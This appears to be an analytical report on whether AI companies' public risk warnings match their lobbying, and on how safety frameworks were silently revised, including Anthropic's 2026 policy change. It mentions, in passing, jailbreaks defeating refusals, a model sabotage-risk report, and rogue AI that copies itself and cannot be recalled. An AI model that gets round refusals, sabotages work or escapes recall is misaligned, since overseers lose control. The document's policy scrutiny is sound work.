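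A company's opposition to a law sometimes contains a safety claim. If the law applies only to dangerous systems, a company that asks for an exemption is asserting that its own system is not dangerous. A company also makes a safety claim if it argues that its safeguards already achieve the law's purpose, or that the harm is too remote to regulate. A critic can apply the matching test to these claims. But a company that argues only that a bill is badly drafted, or that another level of government should act, has made no safety claim to compare with its public warnings.

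### OpenAI and the EU's "high-risk" label

In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act, which placed strict duties on "high-risk" systems. TIME obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and revealed it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the language model that preceded ChatGPT, but it added that people could use the model's capabilities in high-risk ways.

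"High-risk" was a legal category that depended largely on how people used a system, so OpenAI's statement was partly an argument about classification. It was also a safety claim, because OpenAI supported it by describing its safeguards. Customers used GPT-3 through an interface that OpenAI controlled, so the company could review sign-ups and stop repeated abuse. OpenAI would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might support using it to suggest text for a job advert. "By itself" seems to refer to the underlying model, but these safeguards apply to the deployed service.

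OpenAI made a plainer safety claim when it opposed an amendment that would have labelled systems high-risk if people could mistake their text for human writing. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-3 could produce such text, but said it believed that with current safeguards its output "does not mislead people". Its main evidence was a rule that companies building on GPT-3 must not mislead their users, which does not show that all of them followed it.

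Four months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if AI went badly it could mean "lights out for all of us". This does not contradict the paper, because Altman was talking about what AI might become and the paper was about GPT-3.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused to let politicians make them a legal minimum. This criticism is only partly fair, because OpenAI proposed exempting developers that excluded high-risk uses, regularly assessed possible misuse and took reasonable steps against it. OpenAI also pointed out a flaw in the draft, which denied the exemption to any developer with reason to suspect misuse and so gave developers an incentive not to look for it.

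The US government raised similar objections the following month. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes American officials calling risk-management duties for all general-purpose developers "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". The officials were not selling models themselves, but they may have wanted to protect American companies.

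The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put powerful general-purpose models in a separate category with fewer duties. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this category.

In March 2023, OpenAI also demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials. According to the official record, the company told them that developers could adjust an AI's instructions so that it refused to explain how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo notes that jailbreaks could defeat such refusals. OpenAI's statement was accurate about ordinary use, but an official could easily have thought it also covered determined attackers.

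### Sam Altman before the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed licences and tests before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. A new agency would license the most powerful systems and could withdraw a licence from a developer that broke safety standards.

Altman asked for rules that would bind his own company. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* reports that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI. A licence can also protect established companies from new competitors, so the proposal did not necessarily go against OpenAI's interests.

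Later that month, Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the EU's AI Act, and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat. Because he addressed both audiences in the same month, this is closer to telling different audiences different things than most of the examples critics use. But he was discussing two different laws, and he did not tell Europeans that the models he had warned senators about were safe.

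Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who opposed most AI regulation, asked how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like the EU's. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Cruz's wording invited that answer, but Altman's position had changed, because the system of licences and tests before release that he had earlier supported is a form of prior approval.

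Altman did not reject all regulation, and said no when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. He then explained that as he had "learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid of policy going too far. This explanation is a reason to distrust regulation, but it includes no new evidence that models had become safer.

The political setting had also changed. Fortune (2025) described Altman's audience as "largely friendly and deferential", and the hearing was about beating China. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. That may be right, but two years had passed and the committee was different, so we can't tell from the two hearings which change mattered.

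It is more useful to compare statements made within the same few weeks. In April 2025, OpenAI's test report on o3 included its "on the cusp" warning about biological threats. In written evidence to the Senate, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) said that artificial general intelligence, AI that works at a human level in many fields, would create "new risk areas", but he did not name any. The two documents are compatible, but a senator who read only the testimony would not have learned about the biological risk that OpenAI considered close. OpenAI had not hidden the warning, but the testimony was selective in its emphasis.

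Altman used safety as an argument against regulation once at the hearing. He predicted that some "quite safe and robust" models would be unavailable in places with a long approval process. He was talking about future products and specified no hazard or evidence, so nobody can compare his claim with the warning about o3.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to make sure they could shut their systems down, take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe and send the state a statement of compliance. Companies that didn't comply could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*.

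On 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of California's AI safety bill, to oppose the bill. The company said it supported federal regulation that addressed potential risks and kept the United States ahead in AI. It argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

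Altman had signed a public statement in 2023 that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement does not conflict with the letter, because someone who believes it can still want Congress to act instead of California. A critic could fairly ask why OpenAI opposed a state law when no federal law was about to replace it, but that question is about the company's priorities rather than its consistency.

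Anthropic's letters are harder to classify. In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted to let California's attorney general sue only if a catastrophe was imminent or had happened, and it opposed creating a state agency to set safety standards. It urged legislators to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of prescribing how to prevent catastrophes that were "still hypothetical".

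A year earlier, Amodei had warned Congress that AI could enable people to create biological weapons within two to three years, and had asked for mandatory testing and audits. Legislators who read the letter would probably have thought the danger more remote than those who heard him testify, although the word "hypothetical" does not contradict his warning, since something can be likely next year without having happened yet. The letter and the testimony therefore have conflicting implications about the danger, and they also show a change of position on regulation.

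Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. It wrote that applying its own safety framework to a product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities". This argument is almost the opposite of claiming that models are safe, because a company that doesn't know how to test for a danger cannot rule it out. The uncertainty could also justify more outside supervision.

Legislators accepted most of Anthropic's amendments. In August, the company said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. Elon Musk publicly supported the bill, even though it would have applied to large developers such as his company, xAI. The bill's opponents included people who did not sell models, such as Representative Zoe Lofgren, who wrote to Wiener about it (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill that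 September.

### The AI Action Plan, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan and received more than 8,000 responses. In its response, OpenAI warned about DeepSeek and sought protection from state laws. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google asked for federal leadership and warned that state rules could hinder innovation.

Two of Google's leaders described AI's risks differently that year. At a summit in Paris in February, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the biggest risk "could be missing out". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told TIME that AI could be used for good but "could also be terribly destructive". The two men may disagree, but an official who heard only Pichai would have had a very different idea of Google's view of the risks from someone who read only the interview with Hassabis.

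OpenAI also wrote to Newsom in 2025, urging California to align its rules with federal and international ones. It warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". In terms of the earlier arithmetic, OpenAI was claiming that r was close to zero. It could have supported this by listing the state duties that duplicated existing ones. The claim is about the rules' effect and does not depend on whether OpenAI's models were dangerous.

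In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the narrower law that California passed after the veto. Anthropic praised the bill's "trust-but-verify" approach but said it would have preferred a federal law. TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, opposed the bill, partly because disclosures might reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses.

Anthropic was supporting a law that would bind it but require fairly little change, because it already published a safety framework and test reports. Some rivals would have to do more to comply. Anthropic still accepted some loss of freedom, because the law turned its voluntary practice into a duty. Earlier in 2025, Amodei had also opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. He argued that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency, a weaker requirement than the mandatory testing he had requested in 2023.

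In a dispute over the wording of New York's RAISE Act, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the state might impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations, creating "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill covered only developers of models that had cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Clark may have meant companies smaller than Google, but most readers would have thought of start-ups. His statement was misleading about the law, though he made no claim about any model.

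### Testing and state law in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill to regulate frontier AI companies like themselves. A trade group that includes Google and Meta opposed it, according to the Future of Life Institute. The endorsement was a change for OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 1047 two years earlier. OpenAI said it wanted states to share a "common baseline", so it still favored uniform rules.

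Meanwhile, people at the two companies were funding opposite sides in American elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million. The Future of Life Institute reports that the group campaigns against "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

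OpenAI itself published a policy paper in 2026 that called for plans to contain rogue AI systems that copy themselves and "cannot be easily recalled". Testing a system before release is more valuable if developers cannot recall it afterward, so the warning is hard to reconcile with a campaign against such tests. But the warning and the campaign came from different speakers. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says the company does not directly fund any political group of this kind, and Brockman can hold views that OpenAI does not.

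In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, thirteen months after Altman had called prior approval "disastrous". A company can comply with one request without supporting a permanent approval system, and OpenAI may have felt it had little choice.

Anthropic and OpenAI also said in 2026 that they would support an option to slow or pause frontier model development. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together under verifiable terms. Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to consider pausing alone when it revised its safety framework in February 2026.

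### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Summer 2026 index compiles these positions. The institute's staff collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent a survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | SB 315 (2026) | Federal law overriding state laws |
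|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concerns, then cautious support | Endorsed | None listed | Endorsed | Opposed in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | None listed | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Called for federal leadership |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Supported |
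| xAI | Musk supported | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

The table is a useful guide, but it has gaps. It lists no position for Anthropic on the RAISE Act, despite Clark's public criticism. It also lists none for OpenAI on SB 53, although OpenAI was urging Newsom to limit state rules that year. When a trade group opposed a bill, the table counts its members as opposed too, though they may not all have agreed.

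The index does not grade lobbying separately. Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in an area called "information sharing", which also includes whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Readers therefore cannot infer from Anthropic's B+ in this area, or from the B- that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received, how well the companies' lobbying matched their warnings.

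The grading scale also assumes that stronger regulation is better. A company earns an A only if it "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards", so it could lose marks for opposing a badly written bill. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its experts share its concerns. The French developer Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models.

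One of the index's main findings is that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI send reassuring public messages that diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The evidence on legislation is reasonable for Google and OpenAI. For xAI, the only evidence is Musk's support for SB 1047, alongside several blank entries, and this cannot show that the company's lobbying contradicted its message.

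### Collections of alleged inconsistencies

*Artificial Guarantees*, compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, compares what AI leaders say with what they do. Its entries on Amodei and Altman make eight distinct comparisons. Four set a warning or a call for regulation against lobbying, two set a promise or principle against later conduct, and only two set one description of AI's dangers against another.

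ControlAI contrasts Altman's "lights out for all of us" remark with his later prediction that advanced AI would "change the world much less than we think". The first describes what could happen if AI goes badly, and the second forecasts what probably will happen. Both could be true, though the second would leave a listener much less worried. The two remarks show that Altman's emphasis changed over time, but not that he told two audiences different things in the same period.

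These examples are real, and the companies should explain some of them. But they cannot show how common such conflicts are, because ControlAI chose them for being inconsistent. If a company made 500 public statements about risk and 20 submissions to lawmakers, a critic would have 10,000 pairs to compare. Even if only one pair in a thousand conflicted, the critic could find ten examples.

Critics have also compiled a much longer dossier on Anthropic's conduct in Europe, California and New York. It is more informative than ControlAI's list because it often quotes the company's letters at length, so readers can check whether they support the accusations. Its claims about private meetings are weaker because many rely on unnamed sources. It also mixes lobbying with complaints about investors, employment contracts and broken promises. Those complaints may matter to whether Anthropic can be trusted,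 but they do not show that its safety claims varied by audience.

Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, observes in *The White House AI Action Plan* that companies discuss enormous risks on podcasts but lobby in Washington for things such as tax credits to train ventilation engineers for data centres. He is accusing them of selective emphasis, and the omission could matter to an official who hears only from lobbyists. Brakel does not count how many submissions left out the risks. He thinks companies have little choice because they must serve their shareholders.

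Comparing warnings with lobbying also can detect inconsistency only in companies that issue warnings. Meta opposed SB 1047, and its leaders had long played down the risk of extinction, so its lobbying matched its message. Mistral's chief executive calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". Neither company would look inconsistent on this measure, however dangerous its models were, and a developer could improve its record by never issuing warnings.

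## How to tell whether claims moved because of regulation

A safety claim can change for reasons other than a new law or investigation, and those reasons tend to leave different evidence. In two years, Sam Altman went from asking senators to require licences for powerful models to calling prior approval "disastrous". Over the same period, OpenAI trained stronger models, DeepSeek became a serious competitor, and a new administration took office in Washington, any of which could have changed what he said.

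| Cause | What a researcher would expect to find |
|---|---|
| New test results | A dated test behind the new claim, which the company gives to all its audiences |
| A more capable model | New claims about the new model, but the same claims as before about older ones |
| Better safeguards | More reassuring claims about the deployed service, but not about the underlying model |
| Competition | A change soon after a rival's release, including at companies the law does not cover |
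| Legal drafting | More careful wording, with no change in the company's tests or decisions |
| New staff | A change soon after an appointment or departure |
| Regulation | A change around the time of an official act, mainly at companies it affects, and perhaps mainly in what they tell officials |

Regulation and new evidence can change a claim together. A law that requires test reports may lead a company to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, and the result may change the company's view. Lawyers who fear a penalty for false statements may also replace "safe" with "we found no evidence of harm", even though nobody at the company has changed their mind. Regulation changed the claim in both cases, but the new claim may be more accurate than the old one, so evidence that a law changed what companies say does not show that it made them less honest.

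### A study that could separate the causes

A researcher would start by collecting every statement about risk that a group of developers made over several years, recording the date and audience of each, instead of picking pairs that look inconsistent. A complete set would include system cards, launch posts, testimony, letters, interviews and filings. Confidential filings would be the hardest to get, and their absence matters because companies may describe risks differently in documents the public cannot read.

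Coders would then score each statement by how much danger the developer asserts, for example on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 means that the developer rules the harm out, 2 that it found no evidence of the harm, 3 that it considers the harm possible, and 5 that it expects the harm unless someone acts. Averaging these scores treats every step as equal, so a move from 3 to 2 counts as much as a move from 5 to 4. The coders would also record which system and hazard each statement is about, so that the researcher never compares a claim about the underlying model with one about the deployed service.

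The coders should not know when the developer made a statement or who it was for. Someone who expects companies to reassure regulators may read a letter to a senator as more reassuring than the same words in a blog post. The researcher would remove names, dates and greetings, and shuffle the statements. Some clues would remain, since a passage about autonomous agents is unlikely to come from 2022. To check how well the blinding had worked, the researcher could ask the coders to guess each statement's date and audience.

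Next, the researcher would choose a window around each regulatory event, such as six months on either side. The event's date can be hard to choose. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, three months before it took effect, and companies used the time to prepare. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on monitoring by the nonprofit Midas Project, reports that Anthropic published a new compliance document just before the law took effect. Counting those three months as part of the "before" period would miss some of the law's influence. The researcher could leave them out, but should decide this before seeing the scores.

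Finally, the study needs a comparison group, either developers that the event did not affect or audiences that had no part in it. Without one, the researcher could not tell a response to the law from an industry-wide change.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a new law covers three developers but not five others. Blinded coders score the claims both groups made in the six months before the law and the six months after. These numbers are invented.

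| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 3.2 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Other developers | 3.1 | 3.0 | −0.1 |

The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the other developers' change from the covered developers' change: (2.6 − 3.2) − (3.0 − 3.1) = −0.5. If both groups' claims would have changed by the same amount without the law, the law led the covered developers to assert half a point less danger.

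That condition is the weak point of the method. If the covered developers' scores had already been falling by half a point more than the others' every six months, the law probably had no effect. Scores from several earlier periods would show such a trend, but they wouldn't show whether another change coincided with the law, such as new safeguards that only the covered developers installed that month.

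The estimate can also be too small. Developers outside the law might soften their claims because they expect a similar law to cover them. If that explains their entire 0.1 drop, the effect on the covered developers was −0.6. Covered developers might also have softened their claims early. If their claims had dropped from 3.4 to 3.2 when legislators introduced the bill, the estimate would leave out that 0.2.

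A change in the mix of statements can account for the entire shift in the average score. Suppose the covered developers' interviews always score 4.0 and their formal reports always score 2.4. With equal numbers of each, the average is 3.2. If the law then requires more reports, and they come to make up seven-eighths of all statements, the average falls to 2.6, even though no interview or report has become more reassuring. The researcher can avoid this error by comparing reports with reports and interviews with interviews.

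Comparing what developers tell different audiences helps to separate the effect of regulation from that of new evidence. The covered developers' fall of 0.6 could be the average of a fall of 1.1 in their statements to officials and 0.1 in their statements to customers. A new test result would not explain that gap well, because it would give a company the same reason to update both audiences. If both sets of statements fell by 0.6, better safeguards or better evidence would be a more plausible explanation.

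There are also very few frontier developers. The researcher can check how easily chance could produce the estimate by pretending that the law covered a different three of the eight developers, and repeating the calculation for each of the 56 possible groups of three. If the real group shows the largest relative fall, the probability of picking that group at random is 1 in 56, or about 2%.

SB 53 covers the leading American developers, so few similar companies are left to compare them with. The export order of June 2026 allows a better comparison because it named only Anthropic and came with little warning. But with eight developers in the comparison, Anthropic's claims would have a one-in-eight chance of changing the most even if the order had no effect.

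### A precedent from company accounts

Accounting researchers have faced a similar problem. American companies can ask their government for protection from imports, and the US International Trade Commission (ITC) then investigates whether imports have harmed the industry. Managers have a reason to report low profits while the ITC is investigating. But profits might also be low because imports are hurting the company.

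Jennifer Jones tackled this by studying accruals, the accounting entries that make profit differ from cash received and paid. Managers have some freedom over these entries, for example when they estimate how many customers will fail to pay. In the study, Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, used each company's earlier accounts to predict its normal accruals:

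expected accruals = a + b × change in revenue + c × property, plant and equipment

Jones divided every term by the previous year's total assets to make companies of different sizes comparable. The gap between expected and reported accruals is the part that managers may have chosen. If a company's expected accruals, based on its history, were −4% of assets and it reported −9%, the gap would be −5% of assets.

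The unexplained accruals lowered profits more than usual in the year the ITC completed its investigation, as Jones had predicted. This supports the idea that managers adjusted their accounts for the investigation, but the result depends on how well the equation predicts normal accruals. A company badly damaged by imports might write down unsold stock for honest reasons that the equation does not capture. A study of AI developers would have the same difficulty if an AI model improved in ways that its test scores did not show.

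*Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe* (Godsell, Welker and Zhang, 2017) found a similar pattern during EU investigations into underpriced imports. Companies lowered their reported profits less when they were raising money from shareholders or lenders. The pattern was stronger in private companies, which have no share price to protect, according to *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*, Smith School of Business' account of the research.

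Those companies could not easily please both regulators and investors, because both could read the same accounts. An AI developer can write one document for officials and another for investors, so its wish to impress investors may do less to restrain what it tells a regulator. The European result also suggests that if developers adjust their claims for officials, they should do so more in confidential filings than in documents that investors read.

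### Zhu's count of unannounced changes

Nobody appears to have run such a study on AI developers' risk claims. The closest study, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), covers the promises in their safety frameworks. Zhu asked whether someone who read only a developer's own account of a revision would learn which promises had changed.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with their changelogs and announcements. In nine cases a developer had replaced a file with different text under the same web address or version label. Anyone studying such documents therefore needs archived copies to check what readers saw at the time.

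Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had published more than one, and traced 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not.

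Zhu then checked each material change against the developer's account. The account could identify the change and its direction, mention it vaguely (by giving only the general group of promises or leaving out the direction), or omit it. The strict measure counts vague mentions as omissions, and the lenient measure does not.

| Result | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes unidentified, strict measure | 64% | 252 of 392 |
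| Material changes unidentified, lenient measure | 30% | 118 of 392 |
| Changes to existing promises that weakened, removed or relocated them | 75% | 230 of 306 |
| Weakenings unidentified, strict measure | 70% | 130 of 187 |
| Strengthenings unidentified, strict measure | 52% | 28 of 54 |

Some developers plainly announced important weakenings. Meta stated in its changelog that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI, by contrast, did not mention in any of its changelog's twelve items that it had dropped a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. Only an optional clause on outside testing remained. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had given a doubling of progress as an example. The company removed that figure and said in its announcement only that it had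 "sharpened" its definitions.

The silence rates cover the eight revisions for which developers published an account. xAI published no account of its four revisions, so the strict rate of 64% excludes its 88 material changes. Counting them as unidentified would raise that rate to 71%. The rates also depend on how finely a document is divided. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual promises, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

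The 75% figure can make the revisions sound more one-sided than they were. It leaves out 173 promises developers added, including 57 in a single revision by Meta. If additions count as strengthening, weakened promises make up about 48% of all material changes. Zhu also classed a promise as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the share falls from 75% to 70%. Neither calculation shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because adding a promise to publish a report may matter much less than removing a promise to stop development.

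The difference between weakenings (70%) and strengthenings (52%) is also less clear than it looks. On the lenient measure the figures are 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Developers therefore mentioned weakened promises about as often as strengthened ones, but described them more vaguely. On the strict measure, weakenings were harder to identify in seven of the eight revisions. If direction made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Some revisions also have very few cases to compare, such as OpenAI's two strengthenings.

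Longer explanations did not reliably help readers. The strict rate was 70% for prose accounts and 61% for itemised lists, but eight revisions are too few to show that the format caused the difference. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, does not show which edits matter.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding in Zhu's study. Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the coding rules and settled disagreements. Two of the twelve revisions were to Anthropic's own framework, including the one with the most material changes. Repeated runs by similar models can show that the rules give consistent results, but the models might all make the same mistake.

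The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a promise, but less on whether the developer had announced it. On that question, two other Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's final codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote, provided readers know that it includes vague announcements.

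The study's coders also weren't blinded, as a test of regulatory influence would require. They had to see both versions of each framework and the company's account of the changes, so they knew which version came first.

There is a larger difference between promises and claims about risk. A developer could drop a promise to delay a dangerous model and still describe the danger in the same words. It could also keep every promise but start telling officials that the danger was small. Zhu's figures would capture only the dropped promise.

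### Before and after SB 53

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu compared revisions completed before and after the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the strict measure, the share of material changes that were unidentified rose from 60% (92 of 153) before that date to 67% (160 of 239) after it.

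The increase does not show that the law made developers more secretive. The three revisions before the date and the five after it came from different groups of companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind are in both groups. OpenAI is only in the earlier one, and Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver are only in the later one.

| Developer | Unidentified before 2026 | Unidentified from 2026 |
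|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44 of 79 (56%) | 58 of 86 (67%) |
| Google DeepMind | 24 of 32 (75%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| Both | 68 of 111 (61%) | 71 of 113 (63%) |

These two companies moved in opposite directions, and their combined rate barely changed. Most of the apparent increase therefore comes from a different set of companies revising their frameworks. There is also no group of similar developers outside the law to show what would have happened without it.

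Even if every company had obeyed the law, the rate might not have changed, because a company can justify revising its framework without listing each promise that changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

One of the changes has a documented link to regulation. In February 2026, Microsoft changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, explaining in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The EU's Code of Practice, which Microsoft has signed, calls for an assessment at least every twelve months. Microsoft's explanation is better evidence of cause than the timing alone. The change suggests that a legal minimum can replace a stricter voluntary promise, though this promise was about how often to hold discussions, not how dangerous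 Microsoft considers its models.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic made the most disputed revision in Zhu's sample. Until February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, so the company would have to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Many readers took this promise as binding, even though the policy allowed an exception if rivals were careless.

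Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause even if its rivals did not. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but moved stronger security against theft by governments into the industry recommendations. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

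Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Second, the United States had "an anti-regulatory political climate", so the company could not count on governments to impose the same safeguards on everyone. Third, no company could realistically meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic adds in the policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

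Anthropic was saying that it had weakened a promise partly because regulators had not acted, whereas critics generally suspect developers of softening their claims when a regulator may act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, plays down the role of regulation. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery and that the main aim was to fix faults in the old design.

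One of those faults directly affects safety claims. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy could have forced it to stop work. Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements. A voluntary rule, like a law, can therefore tempt a company to deny a danger when admitting it would restrict the company's work. Karnofsky expects candour to be easier now that the admission no longer triggers a pause, which is plausible, but the admission also has fewer consequences.

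Claims may also have moved because a model became more capable. Anthropic's old policy required a detailed case about misaligned goals once a model could do a junior AI researcher's work, and on 10 February the company said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached this threshold. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, that the new threshold is a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer promises the detailed case, although its new risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

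The timing is suspicious, but Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year. On 10 February, Anthropic had also published a report on its latest model's sabotage risk, without waiting until the threshold required one. Dated drafts would show whether the company chose the new threshold before or after its models came close to the old one.

On Gallagher's reading of the legal drafting, Anthropic kept its strongest promises out of the document that the law can enforce, and later weakened them anyway. SB 53 requires a framework that California can enforce with fines. Anthropic wrote a separate document for this purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of using its detailed voluntary policy. Gallagher calls the framework "significantly thinner" and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. Anthropic then removed the promise to pause from the voluntary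 policy.

Anthropic says it wanted its voluntary policy to cover the most important measures and would meet other legal duties in separate documents. Regulation explains the new compliance document better than it explains why the company dropped its promise to pause. Once the compliance document served as the legal framework, the voluntary policy carried less risk of a fine, so Anthropic had less legal reason to weaken it. It still had some legal reason, because SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a promise that a company did not expect to keep might count as misleading.

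Competition is a better-supported explanation. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, telling TIME that the company could not make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The same argument appears at length in the policy and in Karnofsky's essay. These are all Anthropic's own explanations, and blaming reckless rivals makes the company look better than saying it wanted to sell a new model. But the safety and commercial motives overlap, since a company that paused would lose both sales and influence over safety.

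Google DeepMind and Anthropic both revised their frameworks in 2026, in the same political climate. Google DeepMind strengthened 10 of the 16 existing promises it materially changed, while Anthropic strengthened 4 of 60. The climate therefore did not push every developer in the same direction. The comparison is only rough, though, because Anthropic had started with a more demanding promise and had more to give up.

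Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the revision at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

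Anthropic explained the largest change at length but was less open about the details. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which Anthropic did not identify 58 on the strict measure and 27 on the lenient one. For example, it did not say that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards. It had published redlines for five of its other revisions, but not for this revision.

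Anthropic's description of the danger did not become more reassuring. On the risks from biological knowledge, it wrote in the February announcement that it could "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low", though it also lacked strong evidence that they were high. Counting Anthropic's promises shows a clear weakening, but rating how much danger it described would probably show no decrease. The claim that Claude complies with Anthropic's policy did change in meaning, because the policy required less of the company in some respects in March than it had in January.

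In April, Anthropic added a sentence saying it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. This clarifies that the company may pause but does not restore a promise to do so. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by July.

### Promises set against conduct

Researchers can also compare what companies promised with what they did. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

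| Company or group | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Apple | 13% |
| Average of all sixteen companies | 53% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on that commitment.

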